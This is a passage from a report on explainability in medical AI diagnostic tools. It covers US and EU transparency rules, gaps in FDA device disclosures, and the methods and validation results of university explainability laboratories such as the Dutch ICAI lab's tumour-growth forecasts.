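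The rule, known as HTI-1, requires developers to give users a set of facts, often called a model card, about each predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output, its intended use, unsuitable uses, who funded it, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The rule covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, so it applies to a logistic regression as well as a neural network. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the information should help users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe.

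This requirement covers only documentation. A physician who opens the card for a sepsis model can learn whether the developers trained it on patients like hers, but not why it raised an alarm for a particular patient.

ONC's proposed rule, HTI-5, would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and the model card change is one of those revisions. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so the existing requirements applied. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove their model cards in anticipation of the change.

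ONC justifies the proposal by citing the lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The lack of demonstrated utility is a fair objection if the cards are meant to improve bedside decisions. But a hospital committee choosing a sepsis model also needs to know where its developers tested it, even if no physician ever opens the card. Removing the requirement would probably matter most for exempt software, because the FDA does not review it before hospitals start using it.

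### What the AI Act adds to Europe's device rules

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Developers must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

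Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid but doesn't require any particular one.

Article 13 therefore mainly requires documentation. Article 14 comes closer to requiring explanations of individual outputs, since a physician needs some grounds for overriding a score. But the wording allows a developer to argue that a well-calibrated probability, a warning about poor image quality and proper training provide those grounds without a heat map.

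Most AI diagnostic tools count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because they are medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Their manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and the EU's device regulations. Industry associations had lobbied for a single procedure under the device regulations, and the European Parliament had proposed a change in that direction, but the final compromise in May 2026 did not include it.

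The compromise did give manufacturers more time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, delays the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment by a year, to 2 August 2028. An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

Many tools will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells a single copy of a model before August 2028, it can go on selling that model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The effect of the 2030 deadline in medicine will depend on whether public hospitals count as public authorities.

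The requirements may also shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where the device regulations already provide equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Device regulations already require instructions for use, so parts of Article 13 are likely candidates. Taylor Wessing also describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

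### Whether patients can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that organisations make using high-risk AI. The right generally doesn't apply to diagnostic devices, so it wouldn't usually help a patient who wants to know why a hospital's software missed his pneumonia. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, and an X-ray classifier is classified as high-risk separately, because it is a medical device. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 86.

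Annex III does list some medical uses, including software that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, software that sets health-insurance prices, and systems for triaging emergency patients. If a hospital used a triage system to decide who should be treated first, a patient who believed the decision had harmed his health might have a claim under Article 86. That article has not been postponed, but the classification of high-risk systems on which it depends has, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

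Even a successful claim would only require the hospital to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The hospital would not have to provide a heat map or a list of Shapley values, or know which pixels or laboratory values had affected the score. European data protection law separately grants a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but this mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A diagnosis that a physician makes with a tool's help would not normally qualify.

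### What the public can learn about cleared devices

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorizes. Researchers scored 1,012 summaries for AI devices authorized up to December 2024 on how much they disclosed about the model's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. The FDA and its partners issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and summaries published afterward scored only 0.88 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). Some of that rise might have happened without the principles.

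*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* shows what was missing from the records of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023:

| Information reported | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Any details of a study | 53.3% |
| Number of patients or cases tested | 46.7% |
| Where the study took place | 18.4% |
| An assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics | 4.5% |

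A hospital could not use most of these records to judge whether the developers had tested a device on patients like its own. Reporting on demographics has improved somewhat. Of the summaries for 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 15.5% gave patients' race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

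Public summaries leave out some of what developers disclose. A manufacturer may have given the FDA more data in confidence or put more detail in the manual, so a low score doesn't prove that nobody tested the device properly. But outside researchers, patients and hospitals comparing products can't check whether anyone did.

Less information is public in Europe. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* reports that the EU's device regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Most AI tools are in neither group. The EU's public database also doesn't record whether a device uses AI, so it is hard even to count the AI tools.

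### How many devices show users an explanation

Comparing law with practice involves both a product's documentation and what clinicians see on the screen. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined the latter in 104 AI products for interpreting medical images, all cleared by the FDA between January 2016 and October 2023. More products gave no explanation than gave any one type of explanation.

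Most of these products, 59%, were triage tools, which flag suspicious scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. They don't mark the scan or explain the result in any other way, so at least 59% of the products gave no explanation. Among the rest, the usual explanation was a location, shown as a box or a heat map. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round" for a lesion, and five gave a measurement, such as its size. One showed similar images from the training data, and none offered counterfactual images. At most 11 of the 104 products therefore gave more than a location.

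Even these figures may be too high, because McNamara and colleagues count any marking of a location as an explanation. When a tool is designed to find lesions, the box it draws around a lesion is the result itself rather than an explanation of it.

The lack of explanations results partly from how the FDA classifies products. A triage tool may flag a scan but not point to the finding, because its purpose is to change the order in which scans are read, not to assist with the diagnosis. The FDA has had to remind clinicians that triage software for blocked brain arteries can't rule out a blockage. A heat map might encourage them to treat the flag as a diagnosis, so leaving it out can be a reasonable safety measure.

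These counts cover products cleared by October 2023 and leave out AI tools that don't interpret images. By 5 December 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices of all kinds, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Newer products may offer written explanations more often.

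## What explainability laboratories contribute to safe deployment

US and EU rules leave developers to choose how they explain a diagnostic tool, and the explanations in marketed imaging products rarely go beyond a location. University laboratories do much of the work of making models understandable and testing whether that helps. They contribute in five ways, each of which serves a different step on the way to a clinic:

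| Contribution | Step it serves | A documented result |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and open software | Building a model and looking for its faults | SHAP showed the developers of Prescience how heavily its predictions depended on the hospital |
| Audits of other groups' models | Checking a model before a hospital adopts it | Swapping side markers raised one film's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50% |
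| Experiments with clinicians | Deciding what to show on the screen | Dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate when the system explained its diagnoses |
| Tailoring and validation for one clinic | Fitting a model to that clinic's patients and decisions | Dutch researchers forecast correctly whether a rare tumour would grow in 86% of the cases they classified |
| Advice to regulators and hospitals | Setting conditions for use | Rudin proposed that organisations report how accurate a readable alternative would be |

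Of the laboratories' contributions, advice is the hardest to credit with an effect. Rudin published her proposal for a comparison in 2018, but neither the FDA's guidance on decision support nor the EU's AI Act requires one.

### The Explainable AI for Health Lab

The Explainable AI for Health Lab in the Netherlands develops methods and tailors models to particular clinics. It is a collaboration between Leiden University Medical Center (LUMC), Amsterdam UMC and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. CWI's *New ICAI Lab 'Explainable AI for health'* lists Peter Bosman of CWI and Tanja Alderliesten of LUMC as its scientific directors. Both helped develop GP-GOMEA, the software that searches for short formulas. The lab belongs to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI) network, whose profile of the lab, *Explainable AI for Health Lab*,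 lists Karin Blankers as a third director.

The Gieskes-Strijbis Fund, a private foundation, gave the partners 881,947 euros, according to CWI's *Funding for Explainable Artificial Intelligence for medical professionals*. This grant and money from the Dutch Research Council pay for five PhD students. Bosman and Alderliesten presented the laboratory to the press in June 2023, in E Totaal's *Nieuw ICAI Lab voor ‘uitlegbare AI in zorg’*.

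The laboratory's stated aim is to develop models that are "inherently explainable as much as possible". Alderliesten argues that such models build trust, help doctors and patients decide together, and can teach doctors how several factors act in combination. Experiments with clinicians only weakly support the argument about trust. In the Oxford ultrasound study, for example, seeing how the model made its comparisons did not increase trust in it. A better argument is that people can check a readable model. The group's researchers found the fault in their own model for spinal metastases by reading its formula.

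### Formulas, networks and scans

One of the five projects ICAI lists improves GP-GOMEA, partly by making it better at finding constants. If the best formula contains "age > 63", a search that tries "age > 20" may discard the right structure because the number is wrong. *Simultaneous Model-Based Evolution of Constants and Expression Structure in GP-GOMEA* (Koch, Alderliesten and Bosman) therefore describes a method that searches for the structure and the constants at the same time. The project also covers formulas made of smaller formulas. The software is still changing, and *Introns and Templates Matter* (Koch, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) reconsiders how it learns which parts of a formula belong together.

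Another project combines formulas with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect related variables. Each variable has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If age and smoking point to lung disease, and each has two categories, the table for lung disease has four rows, which a doctor can compare with her own experience. Age has to be divided into ranges first, and the best division depends on the arrows. If the risk rises sharply at 70, dividing patients at 50 blurs the difference, and the software may leave out the arrow from age to lung disease. *Learning Discretized Bayesian Networks with GOMEA* (Ha, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2024) describes a method that chooses the ranges and the arrows together. On randomly generated networks with known structures, it recovered the structure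 as well as or better than the leading method. An arrow shows a statistical relationship but doesn't prove that one variable causes the other.

The project on multimodal data, which combines scans with patient records, has produced a system called MultiFIX. In *MultiFIX* (2024), one neural network condenses each image into a few numbers, another does the same for the patient's record, and a third combines these numbers into a prediction. After training, the GP-GOMEA algorithm searches for short formulas that approximate the record network and the combining network, and these formulas replace the two networks. The image network stays, and Grad-CAM heat maps are used to explain it.

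Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data*, tried this on 1,000 public images of skin lesions. Because the patient's record adds little to the image in detecting melanoma in this collection, they constructed a new target that required both:

risk class = 2 × melanoma + (age > 60)

Each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The system nearly recovered this rule, learning the feature T = (age < 63). The version with formulas had a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the four classes) of 83.7%, compared with 83.8% for the networks.

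The paper prints the final formula as 2 × I + T − 1, where I is the image feature, close to 1 for melanoma. For a 70-year-old with a harmless mole, I and T are both 0, so the formula gives −1, but the correct class is 1. The last two signs must be reversed, because the printed formula would misclassify every patient aged 63 or over and could not have reached the reported accuracy. A reader can find this mistake with simple arithmetic, but could not check a network's parameters that way. However, the researchers had built the target from a short rule, so the test could not show whether such a rule exists for a real diagnosis.

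Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues (2025) used real outcomes in a later study, *Automated and Interpretable Survival Analysis from Multimodal Data*. Their system predicted the survival of patients with head and neck cancer from CT scans and records. They trained it on 1,653 patients from a public collection and tested it on 670 others. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 83.8% of the time (a C-index of 0.838), better than the clinical and academic models they compared it with.

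The formulas for the record include age, smoking and tumour stage, as an oncologist would expect. In one version of the model, chemotherapy given with radiation pushes one feature towards a worse prognosis and the other towards a better one. Malafaia and colleagues attribute the first effect to doctors often choosing this treatment for more aggressive tumours. As with the asthma rule, the formula partly reflects who received the treatment, so a doctor shouldn't use it to decide whether to give chemotherapy.

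The image features are harder to interpret. In the version that also used wider, lower-resolution scans, the model did best without close-ups of the tumour, and the heat maps mostly highlighted muscle and other soft tissue. The network may have detected muscle loss in weakened patients, since weight loss is a known sign of a poor prognosis, but the heat maps can't confirm this because they show only location. So a laboratory committed to models that people can read still depends on post-hoc explanation for scans.

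The fourth project concerns uncertainty and counterfactual explanations, which show how a patient's record would have to differ for the model to give another answer. Tromp (2024) wrote a master's thesis on counterfactual explanations under Bosman and Alderliesten's guidance. Work on uncertainty has gone further and includes a model for paraganglioma, a type of tumour. The fifth project is on clinical validation, and its applications include paraganglioma, palliative care and gynaecological cancer.

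### Forecasting the growth of a rare tumour

Paragangliomas of the head and neck are rare, benign and usually slow-growing. A growing tumour can damage nerves and permanently impair hearing, balance or swallowing, but surgery and radiotherapy can injure the same nerves. Doctors therefore often wait and repeat MRI scans. *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (2024) reported that no prediction models existed for this tumour and described plans for one that would help doctors and patients decide when to treat.

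Researchers from the Dutch group built the parts separately. *Function Class Learning with Genetic Programming* (2024) describes a search for formulas that fit the growth of many tumours, with constants adjusted to each patient. In *Deep learning-based auto-segmentation of paraganglioma for growth monitoring* (2024), Sijben, Jansen and colleagues trained a network to measure a tumour's volume on MRI scans and found it at least as good as outlining the tumour by hand.

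The search produced three similar formulas. One is the Gompertz curve, which researchers have long used to describe growth:

volume = c₁ / exp(c₂ × exp(c₃ × age))

The tumour's volume approaches c₁ as the patient gets older, and c₂ and c₃ determine when and how fast it grows. With c₁ = 20 mL, c₂ = 50 and c₃ = −0.1, the volume is 1.7 mL at age 30, 8.0 mL at 40, 14.3 mL at 50 and 17.7 mL at 60. A doctor can plot the curve and see the assumptions behind it. For instance, the curve never falls, although about 1% of the tumours shrank considerably, and it can't represent the few tumours that seemed to stop growing and then start again.

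Many different curves can pass close to two or three measurements, so a single forecast would look more certain than it is. In *Comparing Methods for Uncertainty Estimation of Paraganglioma Growth Predictions*, Sijben, Volz and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 100,000 plausible sets of constants for each formula and gave more weight to those that fitted the patient's scans. They used the weighted curves to calculate the probability that the tumour would grow by at least 20% by a later scan. When the three formulas broadly agreed, the researchers used the most cautious estimate. They called a tumour low-risk if the probability was below 5% and high-risk if it was above 90%.

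They tested the method on 2,547 forecasts for 311 tumours in 208 LUMC patients:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Share in which the tumour grew by at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 424 | 15.3% |
| Unclassified | 1,746 | 62.5% |
| High risk | 377 | 88.3% |

The 86% figure applies only to the 801 forecasts that the method classified, less than a third of the total. Always giving the same answer would have been right for about half of those, so the method did add information. Most of the unclassified forecasts were based on only one or two scans, when a doctor has the least evidence.

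The low-risk group matters most for safety, because a doctor might postpone these patients' next scan. Tumours in this group should have grown in fewer than 5% of cases, but they grew in about 65 of 424 (15%). When the method used a simpler estimate of measurement error, with the same percentage for every tumour, it put 255 forecasts in the low-risk group, and the tumour grew in about 21 of them (8%). Sijben and colleagues prefer the tumour-specific estimate because it classifies about 50% more forecasts. But it also adds 169 forecasts to the low-risk group and about 44 cases of growth, roughly one for every four added forecasts. The simpler estimate therefore looks safer for deciding whose scan can be postponed.

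The test may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had developed the growth formulas on some of the same tumours and all the patients came from one hospital. They say the method needs validation at other centres before it guides clinical decisions. They suggest simulating such decisions next, to see whether the forecasts could safely reduce the number of scans or prompt earlier treatment.

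### How near these models are to routine care

None of the published studies of the laboratory's prediction models reports routine use. The models for breast cancer and for head and neck cancer have passed tests on other patients' records, but nobody has shown that doctors make better decisions with them. The paraganglioma model has not yet been tested outside Leiden.

Another group's work on related tumours suggests that validation at other hospitals would not be enough either. *Utility of disease probability scores to guide decision-making during screening* (2025) describes a model that estimates from blood tests whether a patient has a paraganglioma or a phaeochromocytoma, a similar tumour of the adrenal gland. The researchers trained it on 2,046 patients and validated it on 1,641 others. Its scores were better than specialists' predictions, but specialists' interpretations hardly improved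 when they saw the scores.

Bosman's research on the GOMEA family of algorithms led to a new way of planning internal radiation for prostate cancer, which CWI reports is in clinical use at Amsterdam UMC. The software searches for a good treatment plan and doesn't diagnose or predict anything. Staff can calculate the dose a plan would deliver to the tumour and surrounding organs before treatment, so they can judge the plan without knowing how the software found it. With a growth forecast, a doctor may have to wait years to learn whether it was right, so the evidence behind the forecast matters more.

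### What other laboratories set out to deliver

The AIMS Lab in Washington has had its widest influence through general methods. Its SHAP paper had been cited 100 times by the end of 2018, about a year after publication, according to the group's older website, Lee Lab's *Explainable Machine Learning for Biology & Precision Medicine*. SHAP has since become the main explanation method in fields such as anaesthesia. The lab's current site lists developing and auditing clinical models as one of three areas, alongside AI methods and biology, so much of its work has other goals, such as finding drug targets for Alzheimer's disease. Developers and hospitals have to apply the methods and choose a baseline themselves.

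Rudin's laboratory at Duke wants to deliver diagnostic models that need no separate explanation. One such model, a points score called 2HELPS2B, has entered clinical use. Aaron Struck and colleagues, working with Rudin's group, published it in 2017. It estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures from their history and a few features of their brain recordings. Doctors can add up the points by hand, and some hospitals have used the score to decide how long to keep recording. A score this simple needs little software and no access to a company's model, which probably made it easier to adopt than an image network would be.

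Healthy ML, Marzyeh Ghassemi's laboratory at MIT, focuses on how models perform and how people respond to them. Ghassemi doubts explanations of individual decisions but recommends using explanations for auditing. Her group can also find faults without them. In 2021 she and other researchers compared the errors of chest X-ray classifiers across patient groups and found that the models missed disease more often in under-served groups. She thinks a laboratory should deliver evidence about accuracy, fairness and user behaviour, such as the dermatology experiment with lay people and physicians.

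The Heidelberg dermatology group tries to make AI explanations resemble a specialist's reasons, then tests them on specialists. Several of its members helped apply the idea to prostate cancer in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2024). Gleason grading rates how aggressive a prostate cancer is from the patterns its cells form under the microscope. Dozens of pathologists from many institutions co-authored the paper, which should keep the explanations from depending on one hospital's vocabulary, though familiar words can also make a wrong grade more convincing.

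These aims lead to different advice for a hospital considering a melanoma classifier. The AIMS Lab would look for features that change the classifier's answer, such as a pink tint. Rudin would ask whether a readable model could match the classifier's accuracy. Ghassemi would want its error rates for each skin tone and a test of how doctors use it. The Heidelberg group would have it list the features it found in the mole. The Dutch laboratory would try to build a model from the hospital's own images and records.

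A hospital could follow most of this advice at once, because an error rate and a list of a model's shortcuts provide different information. The advice conflicts when an opaque model passes its tests and no readable model is as accurate. Rudin would require the developer to show that the extra accuracy is real and worth the loss of readability. Ghassemi would accept the opaque model if validation was rigorous enough. For now, a hospital would do better to pay for testing and an audit than for an explanation on every doctor's screen, since auditors have used explanations to find real faults in models, while clinicians have gained little from them.

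### Who tests the laboratories' methods

Laboratories usually test their own inventions. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) presents a method that shows which entry in a patient's record makes a prediction uncertain. In its example, the main source of doubt is the entry for smoking, so a doctor could check it. The developers ran a study with medical experts and report that these explanations helped the experts match their trust to the model's reliability better than an uncertainty score alone did. That is more useful than trust by itself, but the developers also chose the cases, the display and the comparison.

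Such choices can inflate a result even when the researchers are honest. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a model that are all equally accurate, and chance shifts each measured accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The best of the ten will look about 3 points more accurate than it is. Testing the chosen version once on new patients removes this inflation, and a test by another group also guards against the team choosing a comparison that favors its model.

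Other groups can't always repeat the work. The paraganglioma data, for example, are not public, because the researchers had told patients they would use the data only for that project. Someone who wants to check the forecasts has to collect scans of this rare tumour over many years at another hospital.

The Dutch group has published unfavourable results about its own methods. It reported that its growth forecasts were poorly calibrated, and Harrison and colleagues found that a simpler search beat their own improved one. Reports like these make the favourable results more believable, although they don't replace an independent test.

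Studies with clinicians are often too small to be conclusive, and prospective trials are rare, partly because of how laboratories are staffed and funded. A Dutch PhD usually takes four years, and students need to publish during that time. Five PhD students can develop a model and test it on old records, but they could not run a trial the size of MASAI without a hospital network and separate funding.

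### Work that falls to hospitals and manufacturers

Before a hospital can use a published model such as the growth forecast, someone has to connect it to the scanner and the patient's record, write instructions, keep the software secure and meet the rules for medical devices. Someone also has to notice when a new scanner changes the measured volumes and decide whether to switch the model off. Research grants usually end long before a model goes out of use, so these duties fall to a manufacturer or to a hospital willing to act as one.

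Laboratories can make some of this work easier. The Dutch researchers could state how far measured volumes may drift before the forecasts become unreliable. An auditor could give the manufacturer the altered images that exposed a shortcut, so that it can test every new version on them. AEGIS, which has fixed tests for retrained models, is a partial example of this approach.

A laboratory also cannot settle who is liable. Suppose a doctor postpones a scan because the model calls a tumour low-risk, and the patient loses hearing in one ear. The doctor is responsible for how she used the forecast, but the hospital chose the software, and the manufacturer set the 5% limit. It would also matter whether anyone had told her that tumours in this group grew about 15% of the time. She would have learned this from a plain statement of the test results, but not from a readable growth formula.

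### Whether laboratories have changed tools in use

There are few documented cases of a laboratory's finding changing a diagnostic tool that clinicians were already using. The COVID-19 audit examined models that the auditors had rebuilt from research papers. The skin-cancer audit included two publicly available smartphone apps. Its auditors hoped that developers would make repairs, but the published accounts do not describe any.

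The asthma finding led Caruana's team to reject the neural network when choosing between models, before any hospital had used it. In the cases of the radiation planning method and 2HELPS2B, by contrast, research groups put something new into practice.

Hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when outside studies showed that it performed poorly. Epic later released a better version. The studies may have contributed to the change, but they measured accuracy and did not rely on explanations.

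The record may understate the laboratories' influence because a manufacturer can retrain a model after an audit without saying why, and the public summaries of AI devices disclose too little for outsiders to notice. Auditors could check for such changes by repeating their tests on the product's next version and publishing both results. For the two skin-cancer apps, they could run the photographs from the 2023 audit through the current versions.
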